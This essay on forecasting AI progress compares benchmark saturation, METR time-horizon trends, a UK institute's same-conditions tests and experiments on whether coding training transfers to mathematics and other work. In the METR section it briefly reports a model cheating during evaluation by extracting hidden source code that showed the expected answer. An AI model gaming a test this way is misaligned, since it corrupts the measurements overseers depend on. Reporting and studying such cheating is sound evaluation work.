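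Some analysts measure progress by how long a benchmark takes to saturate. Kaliaperumal estimates about two years for GLUE, an early language test, four for MMLU and probably two for SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test. FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, lasted 14 months. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By this measure, AI models have improved faster at research mathematics than at bug-fixing.

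But a benchmark's lifetime depends partly on its initial difficulty, and many, including Humanity's Last Exam, were designed to be just beyond the best models of the day. Faulty problems, like those in SWE-bench, can also keep scores below 100% after models can solve all the valid ones.

### METR's software horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its trend line on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January and found the same doubling time, 196 days, when it kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the January figures, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

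In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction hardly changes the growth rate. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and at 89 days per doubling, horizons doubled about eight times in the two years to January 2026, so the corrected doubling time would be only a few days longer.

A bigger problem is that METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Cotra writes that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in January 2026, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The improvement could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long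 tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those take people. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The data were sparse even before then. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range in 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

Cheating has since made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent program. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts, so coding's growth rate is uncertain for the newest models, even though coding has the best data on growth.

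Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Horizons outside software

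METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same measure to other kinds of work. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long their tasks take people. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

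| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competition programming, contest mathematics, science questions | LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
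| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not measured |

METR's software suite was in the middle of the group, and contest mathematics improved slightly faster, with a doubling time of about three months on Mock AIME.

Computer use trailed software mostly in level rather than in rate of improvement. If time horizons double every four months, a domain where they are 50 times shorter needs about 23 months to reach software's current level, which is close to METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Some of that gap may have come from an easily fixed weakness, since the OSWorld paper traced more than 75% of a sample of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

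Self-driving has improved more slowly than coding. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. However, METR calculated Tesla's figures from drivers' reports of how far the cars went between human interventions, and it thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's software also isn't a general-purpose model, so its slow progress doesn't show that frontier models would be slow to learn driving.

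Many of the human times are rough. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated those for MATH by trying 28 questions himself (he got 24 right). For LiveCodeBench he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes, the times that easy, medium and hard problems typically took him when he was preparing for job interviews. If every human time is off by the same factor, the horizon is off by that factor but the doubling time is still right. If the error grows with difficulty, the doubling time is wrong too, which may be the case for LiveCodeBench. Models' success rates fall so steeply from its easy problems to its hard ones that the hard problems would have to take people 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than five, for the slope to match that of METR's own suite. If they did take that long, the same progress would amount to more than twice as many doublings, and competition programming would have improved much faster than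 METR estimated.

The choice of domains is a more serious limitation. METR suggests that people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress in the next few months, which would leave domains with slow progress unmeasured. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and these benchmarks barely test the skills either one requires.

### Six benchmarks under the same conditions

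Most comparisons of growth combine scores from different testers, who give models different tools and amounts of computing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, removed much of that variation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). The study tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same agent program.

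Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit answers repeatedly within an attempt. In five of the attempts, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct. The limit on the text a model could read and write was between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual limits. The researchers added earlier results from the institute's own 71 hacking exercises, which ten models had taken under similar conditions.

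The study used Kendall's τ to measure whether newer models did better at the largest budget. Here τ is the share of model pairs in which the newer model did better minus the share in which it did worse. The study also estimated how the share of tasks that a model solves on at least two of its attempts changed from the oldest model to the newest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | τ between release date and success | Rise in share of tasks solved at least twice |
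|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 71 | 0.944 | 49 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 0.867 | 63 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.867 | 25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 0.733 | 19 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.414 | 4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 0.067 | 10 points |

The τ values measure how consistently scores rose with release date, not how fast, so τ would be 1 even if each new model beat the last by only a tenth of a point. Six models give only 15 pairs, so 0.867 means that the newer model scored higher in 14 pairs, 0.733 means 13, and 0.067 means eight, which is about what chance would give. On SWE-Bench Pro, the newer model scored higher in ten pairs and lower in four, and one pair was tied. If release date made no difference, a result that good would still occur more than one time in ten.

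The last column is a better measure of speed, and coding isn't ahead in it. Mathematics and hacking gained the most, Terminal-Bench gained about half as much as hacking, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, gained the least. The FrontierMath result depends on only 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training. The hacking results include a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which didn't take the other tests and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

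SWE-Bench Pro's small gain may be due mostly to flaws in the benchmark. Models averaged 67% on it at the full budget, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If the 100 tasks in the study are typical of the benchmark, models had already solved nearly every task that a correct answer could pass, leaving newer models almost no room to improve.

The study also found that token limits bias published scores. Raising the limit from its usual level to the study's maximum added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 1.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Testers already give models large token budgets for coding. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the limit rose, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Published scores therefore understate recent progress in mathematics more than in coding.

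Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test with interactive environments, have risen faster than any of these. The best score was below 1% at its launch in March 2026. Kaliaperumal reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral agent program and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had adapted. The adapted program raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the neutral one. Opus 5's large gain didn't fully carry over to Witness, an independent set of puzzles, where it tied with two models it had been expected to beat.

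There is no comparable record for paid work. In Zhu's price study, only 11 of the 782 models had scores on GDPval and 12 on the Remote Labor Index. Those scores are enough to compare a few models, but they are too few and too close together in time for estimating a growth rate that could be compared with METR's.

### Work that is hard to grade

HealthBench is the clearest case of a benchmark on which scores hardly improved, at least in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. Physicians wrote a scoring guide for each medical conversation, and another AI model awards the points. All six models' scores stopped improving with extra tokens within the usual limit of 16,000. The models may have reached the limits of their medical knowledge, but McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the grader, GPT-4o-mini, may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones. It is a much weaker model than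 the ones it was grading.

METR's November update includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't find any of the results useful. In another, models rate philosophical arguments and do worse than people, Newsroom America reports. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments, along with a machine-learning contest, to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These results show that models are weaker at judgment than at programming, but nobody can calculate how fast models are improving on these tasks until METR has given the same ones to several generations of models.

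OpenAI has published figures over time for real work, although the work is its own AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of tasks that its agents complete without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. At those rates, they would rise about 6-fold and 9-fold over a full year, compared with Kaliaperumal's 5.8-fold for SWE-bench Verified. So the odds of success on this real work seem to be growing at least as fast as on the benchmark, but from a much lower level.

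The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam reads the same data differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. That length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of this length from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

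Both readings can be right. Fitting METR's curve to the figures in the table gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks but were still unreliable on short ones. This is a rough calculation from two data points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range the data cover.

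Some of Naam's gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A two-hour task by METR's measure could therefore count as a 12-minute task inside a laboratory.

OpenAI also breaks success down by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Success varied this much within the profession that coding benchmarks should describe best. The types of task probably differ in length, so the figures don't show that agents are worse at writing code than at other work.

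### Whether the tests create the lead

One possible explanation for the view that coding is ahead is that it really does improve faster, because code is easy to check. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from whether it succeeded, needs a quick and reliable signal of success. A program's tests provide that signal, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is good. Laboratories also spend heavily on this kind of training. Kaliaperumal describes how Moonshot built Kimi K3 for long agentic tasks, and how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for work in the terminal.

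If this explanation is right, other subjects with checkable answers should also improve quickly, as mathematics and hacking have. Subjects in which only an expert can recognise a good answer should lag, and the results on HealthBench and METR's judgment tasks fit that prediction. In that case, a forecaster could extend a coding trend to other checkable subjects, but not to those that depend on expert judgment.

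The other explanation is that coding appears to have improved faster because researchers can measure it. An automatic checker makes a subject easy to train on and a benchmark easy to build and run, so the subjects with long records of scores are also those in which models were likely to improve. METR's data have this limitation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR followed 11 weeks of work inside the company and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind that estimate covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

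On this view, a forecaster can't tell whether AI performance in management or nursing lags behind coding, because nobody has tracked either for long enough. Among the subjects that researchers do track, those with slow progress also have the least reliable grading. HealthBench scores may be flat because medicine is hard for models, or because the grading is too weak to measure their progress.

Testers could distinguish between these explanations by having experts grade the same open-ended tasks for several generations of models. If a lack of tests is merely hiding progress in other domains, experts should see gains about as fast as those in coding. The OpenAI figures come closest to this kind of record. They show rapid gains on messy work, which slightly favours the view that coding and other domains differ more in level of performance than in rate of improvement. However, the figures cover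 only seven months and one company, and the tasks are close to software. The evidence for a difference in rate is no better, as it is mainly HealthBench scores from six models.

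## Why scores rise together: transfer between skills or parallel investment

Scores on coding, mathematics and most other benchmarks have risen together, and how far a forecaster can extend a coding trend to other domains depends on why. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve the model at everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and work on one does nothing for the rest, but developers invest in each separately because customers want them all.

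Skills have transferred between tasks in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

### Why score tables look the same in both worlds

Suppose a laboratory's model scores 50 on both a coding test and a legal test, and the laboratory has $200 million to spend on its next model. In the deep world, where skills transfer, every $20 million adds a point to both scores. In the contingent world, where they don't, every $10 million adds a point to whichever score the laboratory chooses.

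| Spending | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Half on coding, half on law | Coding 60, law 60 | Coding 60, law 60 |
| All on coding | Coding 60, law 60 | Coding 70, law 50 |

If every laboratory splits its money evenly between skills, scores will be identical whether skills transfer or laboratories simply invest in them in parallel. In either case, a laboratory with a bigger budget does better on both tests, so the scores correlate perfectly and a factor analysis finds a single factor. A large general factor therefore can't distinguish transfer from parallel investment.

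The two worlds have different outcomes once developers narrow their spending. Suppose a laboratory puts everything into coding and gains 20 points there. Extending that trend to law would predict a score of 70, but in the contingent world the model still scores 50. In the deep world, the prediction would be right. Burnham expects broad progress in a contingent world only while developers can afford to work on everything.

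Psychologists had a similar argument about human tests. Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general ability. Thomson replied in 1916 that each test may draw on a sample of many small, independent processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. If every test used a random 70% of the processes, and all processes mattered equally, any two tests would correlate at about 0.7 without any general ability. Krakauer applies the dispute to language models. If their scores correlate because the models share an architecture and a training objective, the explanation is closer to Spearman's. If the scores correlate because models learn from the same text, or because later models are better, the general factor is only a statistical summary. Thomson's idea also suggests a possibility between Burnham's two worlds, in which coding practice helps with legal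 work only to the extent that both use the same processes.

### Code in pretraining

Training experiments can separate these explanations because researchers control what a model practises. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) into seven domains, including web pages, books, mathematics and code. They then pretrained models from scratch with and without the code, replacing it with more text from the other domains. The code they removed consisted of standalone programs without comments or explanations. Pages that mix code with prose, such as notebooks, stayed in both versions.

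The model trained with code reportedly scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than the one trained without it. The percentages are relative, which makes small gaps between low scores look large. For example, one smaller model scored 9.9% on a hard mathematics test when trained with code and 13.6% when trained without it, a gap of 3.7 points but 27% in relative terms.

The paper's appendix gives the raw scores of four smaller models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, or "experts". The averages below come from the individual benchmark scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them.

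| Model | Mathematics, with code | Mathematics, without | Programming, with code | Programming, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 33.8 | 35.9 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
| 16 experts | 30.4 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| 5 billion parameters | 42.5 | 43.9 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| 1 billion parameters | 24.1 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 11.0 |

Code raised the programming average by 9 to 12 points and lowered the mathematics average by one or two. The loss in mathematics was inconsistent across tests. With code, all four models did worse on MATH, by 3 to 7 points, but better on OlympiadBench, although the main model did 47% worse on OlympiadBench.

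The models without code saw more mathematics, so the loss doesn't show that code teaches nothing useful for mathematics. Code usually makes up 10 to 30% of a general model's pretraining text. If it made up 20% here, removing it would have left room for 25% more mathematics, which could easily have raised scores by a point or two.

Still, each kind of text mattered mostly for its own subject. When Zhao and colleagues removed the mathematics text, the 32-expert model's mathematics average fell from 33.8 to 17.9, while its programming average hardly moved (29.4 to 29.2). These results are hard to reconcile with a purely deep world, where swapping one kind of good text for another should change neither average.

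Earlier research found that training on code improves reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues got their best overall results when about a quarter of the pretraining text was code. Zhao and colleagues point out that this study counted formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, and pages in those formats contain a lot of ordinary knowledge.

To find out what does help, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to pick out mathematics texts laid out like code, with explicit steps and indentation. They replaced some of the other mathematics text with these, keeping the total amount the same. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 17.56% in relative terms, but scores on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, fell by 6.29%. Programming scores fell by about 1%. So orderly worked reasoning seems to help with hard mathematics, and programs alone don't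 provide it. However, the selected texts were about five times as long as the ordinary ones, so their length may account for some of the gain.

### Reinforcement learning on code

Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model already knows a great deal. *SWE-RL* (2025) used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only on repairing real software problems, and rewarded patches that resembled the programmers' own. The model's MATH score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, which the paper presents as a sign of general reasoning skill. But the original model often gave its answers in the wrong format. It scored 70.9 under a more lenient rule, so the real gain was 2.8 points. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, rising from 86.5 to 86.8.

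In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, on 12,000 programming problems. The table shows how the three models' scores changed, in percentage points. The programming column uses HumanEval+ for Llama and MBPP for Qwen.

| Model | Short programming problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
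| Llama 3.3 70B, lenient format | +3.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | +5.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | +2.6 | −5.6 |

Li and colleagues think code training gave the base model a rigid style, so the scoring program often couldn't find the model's answers to other questions. The instruct version's gain on the mathematics test for the two Qwen models is 15 out of 500 problems, and some of that gain could be luck.

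Code training also helped the base model least. Training on mathematics problems raised its mathematics score by 19.6 points, and training on logic puzzles raised that score by 12.0. Code training raised its score on a different set of logic puzzles from 0.3 to 31.2, but the instruct version scored 31.5 on those puzzles before this training, so the base model had probably just learned to answer in the expected form.

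Researchers disagree about how well code training transfers to mathematics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on code improved scores on mathematics contests, and that training on mathematics improved coding. Comparing results problem by problem, the researchers found no new knowledge, only better use of abilities the model already had. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found mostly one-way transfer in small models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The researchers attribute this partly to program tests, which can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one, and so give a noisier reward.

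Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment, described in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time, then tested them on all six. Mathematics, code and science scores improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) improved substantially only with training on the same domain.

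Training on writing programs therefore did little to improve how well models predict a program's output, although the two skills seem closely related. But the larger model in *SWE-RL* gained 11 to 14 points on a similar test, so the weak transfer may depend on the model or the kind of training.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer works where pretraining has already taught the model a lot, because practice on almost any problem then brings that knowledge out. Scores rose much less on harder tests than on easy ones, even within mathematics and code, and training on other domains barely raised ARC-AGI scores. The setup may have overstated transfer because, for each model, the researchers kept the version with the best average score across all the tests.

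### Agents outside software

The coding benchmarks most cited now are agentic, so whether agent skills carry over to other work matters more than whether short programs help with mathematics. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from office work to coding in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as planning and working with spreadsheets, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more tasks out of 731.

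The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That difference is very unlikely to be chance. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. This suggests that it learned to check its work and stay on task, which helps with office work as well as coding.

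Other explanations are possible. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 3,000 successful transcripts of Kimi K2.6, which could finish office tasks that the smaller model rarely completed. It may have learned the stronger model's habits from these transcripts rather than from reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues also ran the training only once and didn't train a comparison model on software. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in finding that office data is valuable.

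In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments: a shopping site, a box-pushing puzzle, a household or a science laboratory. As the model's score rose in its training environment, its scores in the others tended to fall. Environments that gave the model more information to process and required longer plans preserved its other skills best. Subject matter didn't determine how well skills carried over. Although household and laboratory tasks are similar, training on the box-pushing puzzle led to better laboratory results than training in the household did.

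Software repair has both features, so training on it might help with other agent work, but none of the four environments involved code. The two studies also differ in model size and training variety, either of which could explain why only one found clear gains elsewhere.

### What these experiments say about frontier models

The trained models range from 1 billion to 122 billion parameters, and many started out weak. Some of the measured transfer came from learning to answer in the right format, which frontier models can already do. Cheng and colleagues also found the least transfer on hard tests, which are the ones where frontier models still have room to improve. Both points suggest frontier models would gain less from coding practice than these results imply.

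Larger models might be better at applying what they learn from code to other skills. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but that range is narrow. Frontier laboratories also train for much longer and on many domains at once, and a few thousand programming problems may be too little practice to produce broad gains. At least for models of this size, the experiments are evidence against both a single ability and fully separate ones. Code training sometimes improves other skills by a few points, but it often has no effect or a negative one, which fits Thomson's overlapping processes better than either extreme.

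### Indirect evidence about frontier models

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, so the evidence for those models is indirect. Burnham takes Claude's uneven profile as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The unevenness is small next to the common factor in the same data, but either world can produce a large common factor, so its size favours neither. The uneven profile does rule out the strictest form of the deep world, in which developers can't improve one skill without improving the others equally. It doesn't show how much coding practice helps other skills, since Claude's mathematics might have been worse without it.

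Burnham considers spending on specialised training a stronger argument. Developers invest heavily in reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if coding practice raised every skill equally. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training agents, likewise has separate environments for bug-fixing, web research and everyday use of applications. However, this spending would make sense even if transfer were substantial. Suppose $1 million of coding practice raises a model's coding score by one point and its legal score by half a point, while $1 million of legal practice raises the legal score by a full point. A laboratory that wants a higher legal score would still buy legal practice. The spending therefore suggests only that transfer is incomplete. Burnham also gives no spending figures.

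Krakauer removed the general factor from scores on four tests and checked whether the remaining correlations were stable from one period to the next. Four of the six pairs kept the same sign, which he considers evidence of real structure in the models. This evidence is weak because all four correlations were negative, and removing a factor on which the tests have nearly equal weights forces most of the remaining correlations to be negative. Each period also included very few models.

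Burnham proposes finding an unusual test that no model has trained on and seeing whether its scores follow the general factor. In the deep world, they should. But outsiders don't know what laboratories train on, so they can't tell which tests are unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased sample.

The evidence so far is mixed. Scores on Raven's matrices barely tracked scores on the standard benchmarks, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Open models give clearer evidence. Two families of models trained only on mathematics scored at most 1.2% on the logic puzzles that Cheng and colleagues generated, while models trained on a mixture of data scored 39% and 45%. This supports the parallel investment explanation for that task, though the mixture included the same kind of puzzle.

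### An experiment that would decide the matter

A frontier laboratory could distinguish transfer from parallel investment by giving three copies of one nearly finished model extra reinforcement learning, using the same large amount of computing for each. The first copy would train only on coding, and the second on many domains, including law, medicine and office work. The third would train on easy tasks that the model can already do, to show how much scores change from extra training alone. The laboratory would then test all three on legal, medical and office tasks that experts had written after the training ended.

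In the deep world, the coding copy would do as well on these tasks as the broadly trained copy. In the contingent world, it would do no better than the copy that practised easy tasks. If skills overlap, as in Thomson's account, the coding copy would score in between. It would come closest to the broadly trained copy on long tasks that involve tools, and would gain least on questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

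The tests would have to be large. Ritchie and colleagues' two models got different results on about 15% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If two of the copies differed that often, the laboratory would need about 1,300 tasks per domain for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of three points. GDPval has about that many tasks across all its occupations. A test like GDPval would need even more tasks to detect the same gap, because its graders often disagree.

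The laboratory should also repeat the training several times and increase the coding practice in stages, because the first hours of practice may transfer more than later ones. Few organisations can afford this, so outsiders may have to wait until a laboratory openly narrows its spending to coding, and then see whether its scores in other subjects keep up with its rivals'.
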